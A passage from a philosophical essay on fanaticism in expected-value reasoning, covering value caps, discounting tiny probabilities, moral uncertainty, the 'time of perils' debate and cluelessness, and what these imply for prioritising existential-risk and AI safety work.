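A ceiling also makes remote events matter, because they affect how close the world already is to it. If distant galaxies have contained enough happiness, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be a trivial improvement. A limit on how bad outcomes can be is even less attractive because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, years of a bad life do not seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

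Another objection to capping value is that it can mean refusing a gamble that everyone affected would want to take. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a trillion people in danger and a trillion-sided die that saves anyone who holds the number rolled. If each person has a different number, exactly one of them will be saved. If everyone instead has all the numbers from 1 to 100, there is a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving everybody, and otherwise everyone dies. The second option makes each person a hundred times more likely to survive, though it looks like a fanatical gamble. Someone who values a trillion lives at less than ten billion times one life has to refuse it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, makes the general point that if the goodness of outcomes is additive, capped theories will sometimes choose options that are worse for some people and better for no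 one.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The third answer leaves value unlimited but ignores outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it in 2019, calls it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in a 1714 letter that very small probabilities should count as zero. People do something close to this every day. It also avoids the strange conclusion about the coin that follows from a ceiling on value, because a probability of one half is far above the threshold.

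Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is difficult because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any plausible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability. If we ignored each of these, we would ignore the ten happy years altogether.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. We line up all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes at both ends, except to break ties, instead of removing unlikely outcomes one at a time. But any sharp threshold still produces strange results near it. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it, even if the two chances differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. A milder form of fanaticism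 also remains above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a large enough prize at a probability of 0.000011 is still better than any sure good.

The threshold can also reverse a preference for no good reason. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and we prefer a 1.01-in-a-million chance of a huge prize to a small sure gift. We then learn of a 1% chance that the organizers will cancel and pay nothing, whichever option we choose. The chance of the huge prize falls to 0.9999 in a million, so we now ignore it and choose the gift, although the possible cancellation affects both options equally.

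Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, collects further objections to discounting small probabilities. Yoaav Isaacs points out that someone who discounts will treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as a sure gain of a penny. Kosonen argues that people who discount must either choose plainly worse options or let others exploit them for money. Pietro Cibinel argues that discounting either fails to prevent fanaticism or leads to circular preferences. Shiller, who is sympathetic to discounting, adds that small probabilities add up when people face many independent gambles.

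Discounting may still block Crisford's example about thermodynamics. If the second law has a one-in-a-million chance of being false and the threshold is one in 100,000, we can ignore the possibility. But Crisford's argument applies to every physical limit on growth. If there are 100 such limits, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about one in 10,000, which is above the threshold. A strong longtermist may then ignore new physics if they consider the limits separately but not if they consider them together, and discounting doesn't settle which they should do.

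Ignoring probabilities below a threshold does nothing about the machines, because Theory B has a probability of 1% and no plausible threshold is that high. Wilkinson cites research in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He treats this as a mistake, and it would be odd to build it into a theory of rational choice.

### A fanatic who builds Machine A

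The machines test a different part of expected value theory, its neutrality about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead lets a cautious person shrink the probability of winning before multiplying it by the value of the prize. In one of her examples the person squares the probability, so a 50% chance counts as 25%.

Suppose that the future is 10,000 times as valuable under Theory B as under Theory A, where it again has a value of 1. Someone who squares the probabilities still narrowly prefers Machine B, just like the cautious rescuer who took the square root of the value. Someone more cautious, who cubes them, gives Machine A a score of 0.97 and Machine B a score of 0.01, so he builds Machine A. But he is still a fanatic, because a large enough prize would make him switch to Machine B. The future under Theory B would have to be about a million times as valuable as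 under Theory A.

Meanwhile, a risk-neutral person who ignores probabilities below one in a million is not a fanatic, but she still builds Machine B. So rejecting fanaticism is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing Machine A. Someone who finds Machine B unacceptable needs to say how much caution is right when the probabilities are ordinary and the whole future is at stake, which the dispute about tiny probabilities will not settle.

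### Uncertainty about which answer is right

Most people who study these arguments will be unsure which answer to accept. According to Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, they should then mostly behave like fanatics. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, asks us to suppose that there is a 50% chance that value has an upper limit, and compares three offers:

- 50,000 units of value if value is limited;
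- 10 billion units if value is unlimited;
- a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unlimited.

Ten billion units seem better than 50,000 at the same odds. If value is unlimited, a chance of infinite value is better still. By transitivity, the third offer beats the first. The blogger argues that the same holds for someone who is almost certain that fanaticism is false, since a small credence multiplied by an infinite payoff is still infinite. Beckstead and Thomas reach the similar but more conditional result that any credence in recklessness makes us reckless if we deal with uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility.

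Michael O'Connor objected in the comments that this assumes a common scale. He saw no reason to accept that we can count value, like apples, in the same way whichever theory is true. Bentham's Bulldog answered that we don't need shared units, only judgments that some outcome under one theory is clearly better than some outcome under another. But making such a judgment already involves comparing value between theories, so the answer doesn't remove the assumption.

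The choice of scale can change which machine a planner builds. Suppose she thinks that value probably has a ceiling of 50, but gives some credence to there being no ceiling. Neither view determines how to put the two on a common scale. Suppose also that the future is again 10,000 times as large under Theory B as under Theory A. If both views give Theory A's future a value of 1, Machine A is ahead by about 0.49 if there is a ceiling, and Machine B is ahead by about 99 if there isn't. A credence of 0.5% in unlimited value is then enough to make her build Machine B. If the two views instead agree about the value of Theory B's future, each machine's lead is about the same size, and she needs a credence of almost 50% in unlimited value before she switches.

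Baker's objection applies even if the moral theories share a common scale. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means multiplying the strength of each theory's moral reasons for an option by our credence in that theory, and adding the results. In Baker's example, someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate theory that scores one option at 10 and another at 5. The remaining 0.001% goes to a theory that scores the same two options at 5 and a million, respectively. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the method favors the second option, even though the person is almost certain it is worse.

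Baker considers this a reason to doubt the method. That seems right, because Bentham's Bulldog uses expected value to settle a disagreement about whether we should always follow expected value, and people who reject fanaticism have no reason to accept that way of settling it. They do need another way to act under moral uncertainty, and the obvious fixes have drawbacks. Baker argues that adjusting the theories' scores statistically, so that no theory can outweigh all the others, would make the method insensitive to how much is at stake.

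## What follows for work on existential risk and AI safety

Skeptics sometimes dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and those who do it usually reply that the risk is far too high for that. The dispute conflates three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that one person's work averts it, and that the future will be astronomically large if humanity survives. Crisford's argument concerns the size of the future, so evidence that a catastrophe is likely does not rebut it.

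### How likely a catastrophe is

Many people in the field give estimates that are far from tiny. In 2026, a writer asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade and heard figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer was much more doubtful and, if forced to pick a number, would say perhaps 1%. But people often reason about probabilities of 1%, which is roughly the share of people who have red hair.

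These figures are personal judgments, and some skeptics object to that more than to their size. One forum user suggested that when skeptics call AI risk "Pascalian", they often mean that subjective beliefs with no track record don't justify changing laws. A higher estimate will not persuade someone with that worry, though better evidence might.

### What one person can change

Even if the risk is 10%, one researcher can remove only a small part of it. A forum commenter guessed that almost anyone working on AI safety lowers the risk by at most about 50 in a million, and thought it fairly Pascalian to devote a career to so small a chance. Another user answered that this is one in 20,000, and that people would not normally call a lottery Pascalian if it had those odds and a positive expected return. The commenter replied that it also depends on how much a person stakes, which is an hour for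 voting but most of a working life for a career.

That is a reason for someone to care about the odds that their own life's work will succeed. Those odds matter less to the people at risk, who benefit from everyone's combined work. If a thousand researchers each cut the risk by 50 in a million, together they cut it by five percentage points.

Another forum post defends acting on small probabilities with an example from ordinary safety work. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The post proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply.

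Voting suggests the threshold could be lower still. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the contest is. With 100 million voters, that is at most one in 10 million. The vote can still be worthwhile, because the number of people who benefit from a better government grows with the number of voters. A commenter on the post concluded that even a one-in-a-trillion chance need not be Pascalian if good evidence supports it, as astronomical observations might for an asteroid-tracking program. On this view, a probability is Pascalian if somebody has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

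The case for AI safety doesn't depend on a vast future either. About eight billion people are alive today, so lowering the risk of extinction by 50 in a million saves 400,000 of them in expectation. Saving as many with bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $1.6 billion. The estimate of 50 in a million could be far too high, but a career that achieved even a hundredth of that reduction would still do a lot of good.

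### Two projects

A commenter replying to the 2026 writer agreed that people should care about a 10% risk of extinction whatever they think about the far future, but distinguished this from the small probability that critics have in mind when they compare strong longtermism with Pascal's wager, which is the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction soon makes the comparison more apt, because it makes such a future less likely.

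The size of the future can also change which risks we should work on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the future can only be small, with a value of 1, and a 10% chance that it can be large, with a value of 1,000. Project M lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but only if the future is small. Project N lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, and only if the future is large.

| | Cut in risk if the future is small | Cut in risk if the future is large | Overall cut in risk | Gain in expected value |
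|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project M | 1 point | 0 | 0.9 points | 0.009 |
| Project N | 0 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 |

Project M lowers the overall risk of extinction 90 times as much as Project N, but N has about 11 times the expected value of M. N has the higher expected value as long as the probability of the large-future world is above about 1%. As with the two machines, this result doesn't depend on a minuscule probability.

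Crisford's remark that strong longtermists might worry less about climate change fits this pattern. If only a species that coordinates well can have a vast future, work on climate risk may do most of its good in worlds where coordination is poor and the future is small. That would make it similar to Project M. A strong longtermist would give those worlds little weight, even while believing they are more likely.

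This example only sketches a conflict, because nobody has measured how much climate work would achieve in each kind of world. It also treats the probabilities of the two worlds as fixed, though some projects might change them. A treaty that raised the chance of the large-future world from 10% to 10.01% would be worth about as much as Project N. So anyone who thinks good coordination leads to a vast future has a strong reason to improve coordination, and climate agreements might be a way to do that.

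The same weighting probably leads a strong longtermist to rank AI safety higher against other causes. If AI can become powerful enough to cause extinction, it may also be powerful enough to make digital minds and settlement of the galaxy possible. A strong longtermist will then give worlds with very powerful AI more weight than their probability alone would justify.

In an undated comment written no later than December 2025, Crisford (posting as tobycrisford) replied to a proposal to train language models on text that expresses concern for animals. The proposal's priorities depended on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, was probably only a few years away. Crisford thought this assumption was more controversial than the proposal suggested, though he wasn't confident that it was false. He added that the work seemed potentially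 worthwhile anyway, because more and more people would be using language models.

### When longtermism needs minuscule probabilities

Projects M and N involve a 10% chance of a large future. Whether real longtermist projects can rely on odds that good depends partly on how long their effects will last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines attempts to move the world into a better state that will then persist. Such an attempt has great expected value only if the better state matters a lot, we can make it more likely, and it lasts. The worse state it avoids must also be one that would have lasted. Extinction would clearly last, but survival may not, since humanity could avoid one disaster and die out in the next.

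We have good reason to doubt that we can predict such effects, because forecasts become less accurate over longer periods and small changes in a complex system can have very large consequences later. Tarsney therefore compares longtermist and near-term projects in two models. In one, humanity settles space and the potential value of civilization grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and eventually stops growing. He assumes that we should maximize expected value, but tends to choose empirical assumptions unfavorable to longtermism.

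The case for longtermism looks robust if we are willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. Allowing for uncertainty about the models and their inputs makes the case considerably stronger in expected value, but also more open to the charge of fanaticism.

A simple calculation shows how uncertainty can have both effects. Suppose we are almost certain that each year has a 1% chance of wiping out whatever difference we make, so that it lasts 100 years on average. We also give a one-in-a-million chance to a much more stable world, where the difference would last a billion years on average. That possibility adds 1,000 years to the expected duration, for a total of about 1,100. More than 90% of the total comes from a theory we think is almost certainly false.

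Tarsney's result makes Crisford's argument more pressing. A longtermist can defend a project without fanaticism if its value comes mostly from the scenario with a 10% probability in the last example, but needs fanaticism or something close to it if the value comes mostly from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability. In the latter case, their choice between projects will also depend on what would happen in that very unlikely scenario.

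### Who has to supply the evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that longtermists have justified assigning even modest probabilities to the scenarios their arguments depend on. He questions, for example, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. If the risk is 20% in every century, forever, then a humanity that survives this century can expect to last about five centuries in total, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, expected centuries. If the risk instead falls to one in a million per century after this one, survivors can expect a million centuries, and the same cut adds 10,000 expected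 centuries.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to support longtermism. A 1% credence in it would make the cut worth about 100 centuries in expectation, 2,000 times as much as under constant risk. He criticizes Thorstad for writing as if longtermism faced a serious problem once the hypothesis was probably false. Chappell says that ruling out high stakes requires showing that the hypothesis has a negligible probability.

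Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". In his view, claims like the time of perils are implausible to begin with, and longtermists have not offered enough evidence for them. Assigning one a 1% chance does not supply that evidence. He makes the same complaint about Bentham's Bulldog, who gave Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01% chance of being right. We can also keep naming unlikely claims with enormous stakes, but we can't give a significant probability to all of them. The discussion used a deliberately silly rival, a "time of carols" in which people are tied down and forced to listen to Christmas carols.

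Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was using 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thinks the true figure is negligible. He also rejected the idea that only his side has to provide evidence, since people start from different views about what is plausible. He reads Thorstad as assuming that humanity could not settle other star systems within two thousand years, and he thinks that assumption takes extreme confidence. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter gave a good reason for the difference, which is that people generally don't want to die and so are likely to aim for a low-risk future, while hardly anyone would aim for compulsory carols.

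Thorstad answered that his readers already know how expected value works. He leaves them to choose their own probabilities because his papers don't give adequate grounds for a particular number.

Chappell is right that calling the time of perils unlikely is not enough to dismiss it. In the example above, it contributes more than constant risk does unless its probability is below about one in 200,000. But Thorstad is also right that we can't learn from the arithmetic how probable the time of perils is.

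A commenter in the same discussion showed how a seemingly modest weight on extreme theories can distort an average. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, an exponent of −2. Someone who knew no physics might give that exponent 93% of the weight and split the rest between −20 and −200. The average would be about −9, which is badly wrong.

Chappell said that he too is inclined to resist Pascal's muggers by treating an offer as proportionately less likely when its stakes are astronomical, which is close to Crisford's dogmatic rule. He doesn't apply this in the same way to existential risk because he finds the stakes there much more credible. But if he is right that a 1% chance of a vast future can justify longtermism, that chance can also reverse the ranking of two projects that both reduce existential risk, which is enough for Crisford's original argument.

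### Crisford on cluelessness

These calculations assume that we can at least tell whether an act is likely to help or harm the far future. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes on the forum, denies that we can in a series of posts about "unawareness". We have never thought of many of the ways the future could go, and we can describe the others only roughly. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he concludes that concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to choose one strategy over another. Critics responded during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, held from 17 to 23 August 2026.

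Crisford's entry, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, develops the idea behind his dogmatic rule. He proposes that, before looking at the evidence, we assume that choosing one available action over another usually makes little difference. We should expect the differences to be spread around zero, mostly within the range of welfare that one person might experience. A fragile argument for an astronomical effect will then barely change our estimate.

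Crisford gives no formula, but bell curves show how this might work. Let one unit be the typical size of the difference we expect an act to make before we see any evidence. Suppose we then estimate from an argument that an act will do a million units of good, with a typical error of a million. The standard calculation multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 + 10¹²), which leaves about a millionth of a unit. If we instead estimate from a study that some bednets will do one unit of good, with a typical error of a tenth of a unit, the estimate falls only to 0.99. Crisford would give almost full weight to evidence about the lives that bednets save, and largely ignore speculation about their effects on the far future.

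Crisford makes an exception for cases like voting, where there is good evidence both for the small probability and for at least part of the large effect. A bell curve is too strict a starting distribution to allow this exception. It would reduce an estimate of a million units to about one unit even if the typical error were only a thousand units. Crisford needs a starting distribution that makes large effects rare without making them almost impossible to establish, but he does not specify one.

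Crisford defends the assumption on practical grounds. He imagines a gambler with no memories who sees 99 red balls drawn from a box of 100 and has to bet on the color of the last one. If every possible arrangement of red and blue was equally likely at the start, the first 99 draws reveal nothing about the last ball, and the chance that it is red is still 50%. If simple patterns were more likely, the chance is over 99%. Crisford thinks the gambler may reasonably act on the assumption that makes learning possible, even without any other reason to believe it. He accepts that speculating about the right starting distribution may seem silly, and he doesn't claim that his is the best description of what we know. We also can't test the assumption, because nobody will ever observe all the effects of an act on the far future.

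For AI safety, this approach would probably count the benefits to people alive today, as far as there is good evidence for them, and discard most of the value of galaxies full of digital minds. Project N would then lose its advantage over Project M unless there were strong evidence for the large-future world.

The essay made the judges' shortlist but did not win (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Crisford won a prize for comments that week, including those on an essay about "bracketing", the proposal that we set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide by the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially 2026) defends a version that starts with individuals. For each person, we ask whether one option is clearly better for them. We then ignore everyone for whom the answer is unclear and add up the interests of the rest.

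Crisford tests this on a choice between options A and B when we have no idea which of two states the world is in.

| | Welfare under A | Welfare under B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 in either state | 0 in either state |
| Person 2 | 10 in the first state, 0 in the second | 0 in the first state, 20 in the second |
| Person 3 | 0 in the first state, 10 in the second | 20 in the first state, 0 in the second |

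A is clearly better for Person 1, but we can't say which option is better for either of the others, so the rule chooses A. Yet in every state, total welfare is 20 under B and 11 under A. Impartial Partially accepts this result, because reasons to help come from individual people and only Person 1 has a clear complaint. Andreas Mogensen, one of the judges, was not fully convinced. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

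Crisford offered a different counterexample. Suppose an act gives him a tasty snack and leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will stay buried for 100 years and then very probably injure someone. He also expects the act to have a significant effect on the long-term future, but he can't tell whether that effect will be good or bad. The rule excludes the injured person because they might gain or lose much more from that effect than from the cut. It still counts Crisford, who gets a snack, so it recommends the act. He could accept a theory that implied the act was wrong or gave no verdict, but not one that recommended it.

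Impartial Partially replied that if we are clueless about how the injured person's whole life will go, then their welfare gives us no reason either way, though there are other moral reasons not to leave glass where it will cut someone. Another commenter pointed out that Crisford may be just as clueless about how the snack will affect the rest of his own life, in which case the rule would ignore him too. Crisford answered that he could stipulate that the long-term effect begins only after his death. He also said that if he were the injured person, he would rather not be cut, whatever else he was clueless about. He admitted he wasn't sure this reasoning was coherent.

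Another objection was that Crisford had made his example persuasive by grouping all the uncertain effects together. He then made the long-term effect more specific. In this version, the act changes the chance of a dictatorship lasting many thousands of years, but he can't tell whether it raises or lowers that chance. The probabilities of causing and preventing the dictatorship are both small and very imprecise, but either could outweigh the snack and the injury in expectation. His intuition about the case did not change.

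He suggested that we might ignore the dictatorship because its probabilities are so imprecise, while the injury is nearly certain. This seemed to him a better test than asking who each effect falls on. But he accepted that ignoring whatever we are clueless about doesn't solve the general problem, because what we ignore can depend on how we group the effects. He said a complete answer would practically require another competition entry.
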